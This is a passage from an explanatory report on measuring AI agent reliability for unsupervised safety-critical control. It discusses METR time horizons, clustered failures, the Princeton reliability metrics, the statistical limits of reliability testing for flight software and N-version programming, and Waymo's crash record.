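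More fundamentally, the calculation treats METR's hours as operating time, when they stand for the difficulty of a task. An hour of level flight is hardly more difficult than a minute of it, while an engine fire may last only a few minutes and be harder than anything else in a pilot's career. No one has shown that level flight or an engine fire belongs at a particular point on METR's scale.

When the failure rate falls during a task, the estimated risk also depends on what counts as one task. In the worked example, the Weibull curve gives an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task. It gives a 97% chance of completing a one-minute task, but only an 18% chance of completing 60 of those in a row if failures are independent, because each new task starts again at the high initial failure rate. With a constant failure rate, the chance is 94% either way. Someone applying the Weibull curve to a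 flight would therefore have to decide whether to treat it as one long task or thousands of short ones, and that choice changes the estimated risk many times over.

Many of the failures that METR counts would do no harm in a cockpit, so the calculation could be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. The task-length data do not show which error is larger.

### Failures that cluster by task

The 18% above depends on tasks being independent, and METR's results for GPT-5 show how far from independent failures can be. The model's 50% time horizon on METR's earlier suite was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, from 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had a 50% chance of success on every task, six independent runs of a task would all end the same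 way only 3% of the time.

The pattern is milder for longer tasks. METR's suite had 19 tasks longer than eight hours when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra reports that the model solved four of these reliably and ten some of the time, which leaves five it never solved.

An agent that fails a task one time in ten will still pass it six times in a row more often than not, so six straight passes don't show that it always succeeds. Even so, the results are much more consistent with an agent being able to do some tasks and not others than with it failing at random moments.

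This clustering weakens several common ways of making a system more dependable, the simplest of which is trying again. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, three attempts would leave only 12.5% of tasks unsolved. But if it always failed a third of the tasks, always solved another third, and had a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, three attempts would leave 37.5% unsolved, and no number of attempts would reduce that below 33%. Trying again also requires someone or something to notice the failure while there is still time.

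Voting among copies of an agent has the same weakness. If an agent makes the wrong decision 1% of the time and three copies fail independently, the majority will be wrong in only 0.03% of decisions. But if half of the wrong decisions occur in situations where every copy always fails, the majority will still be wrong in about 0.5%. Voting then only halves the error rate, instead of cutting it by a factor of more than 30.

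If engineers can recognise in advance the situations that an agent always gets wrong, they can exclude them from its operating domain. They could not do this if the failures were random instead of clustered. To recognise these situations, they need to know what the failed tasks have in common, which a success rate does not show.

Clustering also makes test results look more precise than they are. Six runs of a task that an agent always fails are hardly more informative than one. With the three equal groups assumed above, six runs of the same task would provide about as much information on the overall success rate as 1.4 runs of different tasks. If this held for the whole suite, its 1,368 runs would be equivalent to about 316 independent ones. Agents also tend to get similar results on related tasks, and METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families.

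METR allows for this by resampling families first, then tasks and then runs when it calculates confidence intervals. The fuller model in Fithian and Nguyen's reanalysis gives less weight to repeated runs for the same reason. A company that skipped this step could run 1,000 simulated emergencies 1,000 times each and report a million trials, even though it would have good evidence about those 1,000 emergencies but little about a new one.

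Even the 80% time horizon is disputed, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted a model that gives each task its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated an 80% time horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

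METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the hard tasks, since they fit it to the results of every task at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% time horizons for leading systems about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss's were so short because the human times for many tasks are only estimates, and errors in them look like differences in difficulty. His explanation is plausible, and Moss accepted that METR's figure does not describe a task of average difficulty. Still, specialists using essentially the same data reached 80% time horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten, and the gap must be wider at 99.99%.

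### Recovery, or a mix of easy and hard tasks?

If κ is below 1 because agents notice and repair their mistakes during a task, that supports the last step of the inference, the claim that a system can recover from a failure before harm follows. But the same curve can arise without any recovery, as Ord had already noted in a footnote to his original paper.

If half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in every hour and the other half carry a 1% risk, agents fail 25.5% of the time on average in the first hour. Most of the runs that survive are on the easier tasks, so the average risk drops to 17% in the second hour and to 4% by the fifth. This happens even though the risk on each task stays constant and agents never correct their mistakes.

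Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. A mix of tasks that each have a constant failure rate can produce any Weibull curve with κ up to 1, and any logistic curve with b up to 1. When he simulated a mix of constant-rate tasks, the fitted κ was 0.53. Tasks whose failure rates rise can also produce the same curves. Hamilton's estimates therefore cannot show that failure rates fall within a task, however much data of the same kind METR collects.

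Repeated runs can help show whether failure rates change during a task, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. If each task has a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. If failure rates fall as a task goes on, the single task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if they rise, it is shorter.

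Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the typical model on METR's newer suite, the equivalent task was about 1.6 hours long, which corresponds to a κ of about 1.5 within tasks and so to a rising failure rate. For nine of the ten leading models, the confidence interval was consistent only with a rising rate, but this held for none of the ten when he kept only the tasks with measured human times. In none of his main analyses was any model's interval consistent only with a falling rate. These data therefore provide no good evidence that agents recover as they go, and only fragile evidence that they get worse.

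Both readings also assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts one hour. This can't be tested with METR's data, because each task has only one length. Zhao therefore built a task that comes in two lengths, a chain of small sums in which each answer feeds into the next. He tested the model Qwen3-8B on 100 such chains, eight times each, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps.

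The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued. Accuracy dropped most on steps 19 to 24. In a repeat of the experiment with different settings, 1.8% of the runs that were correct through step 18 failed on those steps in the short version, compared with 13.4% in the long one. The success rate of a second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell further, by 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when Zhao lengthened the chain to 96.

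Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, which added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). A smaller effect remained even when Zhao wrote out every sum in full, so that no step depended on the one before. These are small models doing artificial arithmetic, and leading agents may behave differently. But the experiments contradict the premise of Ord's chain of steps, that a step's chance of failure does not depend on what surrounds it. Short tests could therefore underestimate the error rate of an AI controller that has to keep track of a long flight or shift, even if the tests included every decision it has to make.

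When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of the short version. But he had to supply the correct answer to step 24. An unsupervised controller could restart this way only if something other than the controller could confirm the current state of the task.

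## The Princeton study: measuring agent reliability apart from success

A success rate shows how often an agent fails but not what its failures are like. Suppose two agents each fail one task in five. One always fails the same tasks and reports low confidence on them, while the other fails at random and reports success. The first would be much easier to make safe. Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, set out to measure such differences separately from success. They compared how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns:

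- Consistency: the system gives the same results when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: performance holds up when conditions change or tools fail.
- Predictability: the system's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Bounded harm: the failures that do occur are not severe. The team calls this dimension "safety".

The team split these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, their account of the study, that they finalized the list before running any experiments so that the results could not influence it.

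### What the metrics measure

Outcome consistency is the most relevant metric for unsupervised control. The team runs each task several times and calculates

C = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. If an agent solves a task four times in five, p is 0.8 and the task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes in five score only 0.04. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, because the metric concerns whether results repeat and ignores whether they are good.

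An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task scores about 0.04 over many runs. With only five runs per task, the formula scores erratic agents too high. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because chance alone moves its results away from an even split.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that completes 75% of tasks as originally worded and 63% after rewording scores 0.84. Because the ratio compares averages, changes on individual tasks can cancel out. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, it would still score 1.

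Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. Discrimination matters more for unsupervised control because a system that has to fall back to a safe state needs some sign of when to do it.

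### How the team tested 15 models

The team tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

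Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, which removes one major source of variation. The team then repeated the tasks with changes. It used GPT-4o to reword the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. It also changed data formats, such as how dates are written, and made each tool call fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

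The fault test was milder than the 20% figure suggests. In the team's pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore meets a lasting fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

### Small gains over 24 months

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, gives these ranges for the 15 agents:

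| Metric | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.99 |

With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.87 means the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 14 to 20% of tasks, depending on how the runs split. The lowest score, 0.55, implies mixed results on 47 to 70% of tasks. An agent can also score well by failing the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent completed only 17% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

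Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways to solve a task.

Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, though it probably helped that the faults were mild. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and drift further from the answer with each step. An autopilot would meet this problem less often than an agent acting on radio calls or clinical notes, because instruments send data in fixed formats.

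Calibration improved clearly in newer models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, for most models, keeping only the most confident results was no better than picking results at random. The team also asked agents for their confidence only after each task, whereas a controller would need the warning before it acted.

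Whether the overall gains in reliability are "small" depends partly on the scale. The least accurate agent scored 0.69 for overall reliability, and the most accurate, which completed 80% of tasks, scored 0.85. The most accurate agent failed about a quarter as many tasks as the least accurate, but its shortfall from perfect reliability was about half as large, so reliability lags accuracy on this comparison too. However, outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, and another two-ninths depend on whether an agent repeats the same actions at the same cost, which matters less for safety.

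Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect agents to reach perfect reliability in three years, although they concede that a straight line through their early results would reach it by then. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Why harm stays out of the average

To measure harm, the team had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. Each task with a violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on the worst violation in it. The safety score is then

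1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations, and severe violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall average because an average would hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. The formula gives it a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, this agent's overall score would be only 0.0025 lower than if it never did harm. They therefore treat any drop in safety as a reason for concern, whatever the other scores.

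The safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, because the scale makes the worst violation only four times as bad as a minor one. The FAA avoids this problem because it requires worse classes of failure to be rarer and doesn't add the classes together.

### Limits of the study

Neither benchmark involves controlling anything physical. The team used only one scaffold, or set of agent software, for each benchmark, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) suggests that this limitation matters. In 42% of that study's combinations of task and setup, an agent finished in some runs but not in others, and the share ranged from 18% to 72% across four tasks. The team also relied on GPT-4o to judge violations, and an AI judge can miss a violation or flag one that did not occur.

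The team has corrected some of its measurements. Its original formula for outcome consistency gave a task 0 if any of its runs disagreed, so the score was the share of tasks on which all runs had the same result. Four readers spotted the mistake. For safety purposes the old version may be more useful, since an agent that fails an emergency drill once in five attempts is unacceptable.

The Princeton team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, often directly from copies of the benchmark online. It closed the gaps it found before publishing the final results. In a safety case, such a leak, if undetected, would make memorised answers look like dependable behaviour.

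### Would enough capability make these metrics redundant?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that improving accuracy is enough to make agents reliable, but only if the agents become perfect. A perfectly accurate agent is also consistent, and it can truthfully state full confidence every time. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on an identifiable set of tasks, which engineers can guard against, while the other may fail on different tasks in every run.

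Later work on newer models supports this reply. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a gap of 9 percentage points. But Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts and Kimi-K3 solved 17.6%, a gap of 30 points. A buyer who compared only success rates would have badly underestimated the difference between the two models.

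*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the Princeton metrics to the CORE-Bench benchmark, where accuracy had become too high to tell agents apart, and finds that the metrics still distinguish them. Agents reported less confidence after more tool errors, but the number of errors did not correlate with success.

Rabanser and colleagues estimate that in high-stakes autonomous work, the nature of failures would stop mattering at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. Even the top of that range is too low for the controller described earlier, which makes ten safety-critical decisions an hour. At 99.999% accuracy, it would fail too often for the lowest SIL, and it would still matter a great deal whether its errors were harmless and whether the system noticed them.

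### Recovery and the whole run

The Princeton metrics test whether an agent still finishes its task when a tool fails. They don't measure how quickly an agent detects its own mistake, or whether it can undo the damage. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add two dimensions for systems that act on the world. Recoverability covers whether failures can be detected, stopped, reversed or contained, and is measured partly by the average times to detect and repair a failure. Governability covers whether people can audit and constrain what the system does.

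Detection time is useful in a safety argument only when compared with the time available to respond. Ten seconds is fast enough to catch a wrong refund, which a company can reverse the next day, but it may be too slow for an error on an aircraft close to the ground.

Pan and colleagues also argue for judging the whole run instead of the final result, because an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. An agent that stops and asks for help has failed its task but may have behaved safely. Under unsupervised control, asking for help is useful only if the system can also reach a safe state and wait there.

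One whole-run measure they suggest is the share of unsafe actions that safeguards intercept before any outside effect, which is close to coverage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler one, the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines. It counts only whether checks ran on time, so a system could score 100% even if its checks missed every error.

### What a reliability profile could add to a safety case

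Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics do not estimate this probability. General-purpose agents have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed range of tasks or conditions. These obstacles are smaller for trains and insulin pumps, because their safety cases must already list the hazards and state the operating domain. A manufacturer could repeat the Princeton tests within that domain, using simulated emergencies instead of airline bookings.

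Such tests would be most useful for ruling systems out. An agent that responds differently to the same emergency on different runs should not control a train, however high its average score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each metric before testing and never combining the metrics into one score, so that a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on another. The tests could also show whether an agent's confidence is good enough to use as a trigger for a fallback. In the Princeton results it was not good enough, because discrimination was no higher than 0.75.

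Passing would establish much less. A profile, like a time horizon, may no longer hold after the agent's setup changes. Pan and colleagues also found no field records that pair agents' failures with hours of use, and without such records nobody can calculate a failure rate from experience.

High consistency does not make copies of an agent fail independently either, since copies of a perfectly consistent agent would all fail on the same tasks. A profile of this size also provides little evidence about rare failures. Each agent was run five times on 191 tasks under normal conditions, for a total of 955 runs, and an agent that failed dangerously once in 10,000 runs would most likely have no dangerous failure in that many.

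## Proof by testing and operation: flight software and driverless cars

A perfect test record does not show how often a system would fail in a longer test. Flight software engineers have faced this problem for decades, because their targets are so strict that no practical test could be long enough to show they have been met. Developers of driverless cars have an easier target, the human driver. Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to show that they do better than human drivers on most measures.

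### How long a failure-free test must run

If a system's failure rate is a constant r per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below r needs a test so long that a system with a rate of r or more would get through it at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives

T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

The failure-free hours needed to support a claimed hourly failure rate are about 3 divided by that rate for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by it for 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies both figures to the safety integrity level (SIL) bands. For a function that works continuously, a SIL 4 claim requires at least 300 million hours without failure at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, the FAA's limit of one failure per billion flight hours requires 3 billion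 hours, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft.

These are the shortest tests that could succeed. If the system fails once, the 3 rises to 4.7. If the developer then changes the software, strictly speaking, the count has to start again.

The same formula applies to benchmarks, with runs in place of hours. If an agent passed all 1,368 runs of METR's suite, the lowest failure rate the result could support would be about 0.2% per run. If repeated runs of a task always ended the same way, only the 228 tasks would count as separate tests, and that rate would rise to 1.3%. If related tasks also succeeded or failed together, only the 79 task families would count, and the rate would be just under 4%.

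Even these figures assume that the test resembles the real work. Ladkin and Littlewood set four conditions for using the formula: the chance of failure stays constant, each run starts from the same known state, testers notice every failure, and inputs in service follow exactly the same distribution as inputs in the test. The last condition must hold even for rare inputs. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular input switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. Years of operation without that input are no evidence about a new use in which it sometimes occurs. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation, but it soon stopped working properly after they switched on a GPS jammer.

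An AI agent that remembers earlier steps does not start each decision from the same state, and Zhao's experiments suggest that this affects its error rate. Ladkin and Littlewood would let a tester treat everything between two resets as a single input. If an agent kept a whole flight in memory, each input would be an entire flight, and no two flights are identical.

### Why fixing faults does not shorten the wait

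In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether anything could avoid the long tests needed to demonstrate very high reliability. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy of a system that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

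One hope at the time was the reliability-growth model. Developers test a program until it fails, fix the bug, and repeat. They then fit a curve to the falling failure rate and use it to estimate the rate after the latest fix, which they have not yet had time to measure.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the chance of failure to about a quarter of its previous value. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the curve reached the target after 23 fixes. But testers can find a bug only once it causes a failure, and after 22 fixes failures would be extremely rare. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

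Faster testing helps, but not enough. Even at 1,000 times normal speed, the last bug in a system that handles only one input a minute would take 19 to 66 years to appear. These calculations assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

Unlike these programmers, AI developers can use training to remove many kinds of failure at once, including some that nobody has observed, so an AI system might reach a very low failure rate without centuries of fixes. Confirming that rate would still take 3/r hours. If time horizons keep growing exponentially, developers could one day build a system that meets the FAA's limit but have no way to measure whether it does.

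Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They used Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with test results. For someone with almost no prior knowledge, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a T / (T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 10,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of failing in the next 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and redundant design. Combining all the evidence raised the reliability that engineers could demonstrate, but not to the required level. This is the main reason aviation relies on development assurance for software instead of a measured failure rate.

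### Separately written programs that fail together

Redundancy would close the gap if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that vote once a second and are each wrong once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two of them will be wrong at the same time in about three of every trillion executions, or roughly once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one failure in 100 hours. Assuming independence can therefore lower the estimated failure rate by a factor of a million without any additional testing.

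Engineers had hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to work separately on the same task, writing a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

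Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Several students, for instance, forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The student with the most experience of real-time software made several mistakes that others also made. This may be because some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places even if they never speak to each other.

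Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far from one small program. They concluded that voting may help much less than the independence calculation predicts, but not that it is useless. They recommended against relying on voting where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

More testing of the same kind could not establish independence at the levels aviation needs. Butler and Finelli suppose that each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably record no joint failures. Engineers might then assume independence and calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours, when the real rate would be more than 300 times higher.

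Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether programs written by AI would be more varied. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they repeated the experiment with 23 AI models in five agent systems, writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

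Using different suppliers gave little protection against shared failures. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. An operator who bought a backup controller from a second AI company could not assume that it would catch the first controller's mistakes.

Ron and colleagues still consider voting worthwhile. When they combined the programs into every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. However, one program accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the other 47 averaged 173 failures each, so most of the gain came from outvoting that program, which a longer acceptance test would have caught. Groups in which two members shared the circle mistake got little benefit from the third.

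### One model in every vehicle

Companies that operate fleets usually install the same software in every vehicle, rather than only sharing a specification. Evidence accumulates quickly as a result, since 3,000 cars gain 3,000 hours of experience every hour, but any fault in the software is present in every car.

Suppose that each of 3,000 cars fails on average once in 3,000 days. If the failures are independent, about one car fails each day, and the company can send someone to deal with it. But if the failures all have the same trigger, such as an unusual signal from a satellite, the whole fleet runs perfectly for years and then fails within minutes, even though the average failure rate is the same.

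A shared trigger also makes the test record misleading. A seven-year trial of this fleet would have a 43% chance of recording no failures. After a trial with no failures, anyone who counted its 7.7 million car-days as separate tests would conclude that a car fails less than once in 2.5 million days, when the real figure is once in 3,000 days.

Less dramatic common-cause failures have already affected driverless taxis. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost its entire fleet after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

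A shared fault does have the advantage that one update can correct it everywhere, provided the update works. Waymo's cars had also driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to examine whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...* (2026). That alone does not prove the fix failed, because the fleet was growing and people may have started to watch for the problem. But reliability-growth models rest on the assumption that each fix removes its fault,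 which is harder to guarantee for a neural network.

### Ways to manage with less testing

Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to someone who knows almost nothing about a system in advance, but engineers usually know more. Ladkin and Littlewood cite later Bayesian work that combines test results with evidence that a system has no faults, such as formal proofs or a record of careful development.

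Suppose this evidence justifies 90% confidence that a system has no dangerous faults. If the system then runs for T hours without failing, its chance of failing in the next T hours is at most 2.6%, instead of 50%. This limit holds whatever the failure rate would be if the system did have dangerous faults. A system with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate will probably survive the next T hours too.

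With a million hours of testing, this prior belief would lower the expected failure rate from one in a million hours to about one in 25 million, still 40 times the FAA's limit. Meeting the limit would take 99.7% confidence that the system had no dangerous faults. Engineers might reach that confidence for a simple program that shuts down an overheating reactor, but it is hard to see how anyone could for a large AI model, since leading agents still occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The Bayesian argument would therefore be more useful for a simple monitor that watches an AI system than for the system itself.

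Another reply is that software may not need to be so dependable from its first day. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work by Bishop (2013), who takes into account that developers correct faults after they cause failures, and that other safeguards keep many failures from becoming accidents. Both limit the number of accidents to expect over a system's life. This justifies putting a system into service only if the public can accept the early failures and the corrections work.

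Less extreme targets are also easier to test. Ashmore (2014), who worked at a British defence laboratory, had built a test rig that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer would need less than eight minutes to run the 4.6 million tests that support a rate of one failure in a million demands with 99% confidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore argues that even a rough failure rate is useful, because engineers who assume that software never fails may spend their effort on the wrong parts of a system.

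This requires realistic inputs, hardware that behaves like the real thing, and an automatic way to tell whether each answer is right. For AI controllers, the automatic check is the hardest of these to provide, because their decisions in an emergency are difficult to score. Ashmore also found the approach much less plausible for software that runs continuously, where 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours of testing.

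Simulation can supply those hours if it is realistic enough. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulated city in which other road users behave as they do in real traffic. In about 6,000 test drives, Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashed once every 240 miles, or about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A simulator can therefore expose a poor system quickly, but a good result in this one would not have shown that the program was safe, because the program received the true positions of all nearby objects and the true state of every traffic light. The drives tested how it planned its route but not whether it would have detected a pedestrian. More simulated hours would not have helped, because a simulation cannot reveal failures whose causes its designers left out.

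### Driverless cars: from an estimate to a record

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the failure-free bound to driverless cars. At the time, American driving caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

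Ten years later, the fleets are much larger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets with what average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
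|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo takes the crash figures for its own cars from the reports that NHTSA requires, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because police never hear of about a third of them. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

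The figures for serious injuries imply three such crashes, where average drivers would have had 58. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of three. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is therefore likely between 85% and 99%.

Other kinds of data support the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's insurance claims for injuries were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reduction in crashes at intersections. Waymo's first comparison, at 7.1 million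 miles, showed 80% fewer injury crashes, so the advantage has persisted while the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. The company points instead to a simulation of fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation covered only crashes that people had caused, so it could not reveal a fatal mistake that only a machine would make.

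### What the crash figures leave out

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on which drivers it is compared with. Its injury crash rate is fairly similar across cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has no comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

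Quartz (2026) reports criticism that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record would not justify letting the cars drive in a Minnesota winter.

Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff when their software cannot determine how to proceed. This is still largely unsupervised control, because nobody is monitoring for mistakes that the software does not detect. But the crash record covers cars that had this help, so a company that removed the staff could not rely on that record.

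Crash rates can also miss a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, but the company reported no collisions from this, so the incidents did not affect its injury figures. Even if one of the cars had killed a child, the overall rates would still have looked excellent. A system can be safer than people on average and still be worse than them in a particular situation, which engineers can often find only by looking for it.

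### Why this route was open to cars

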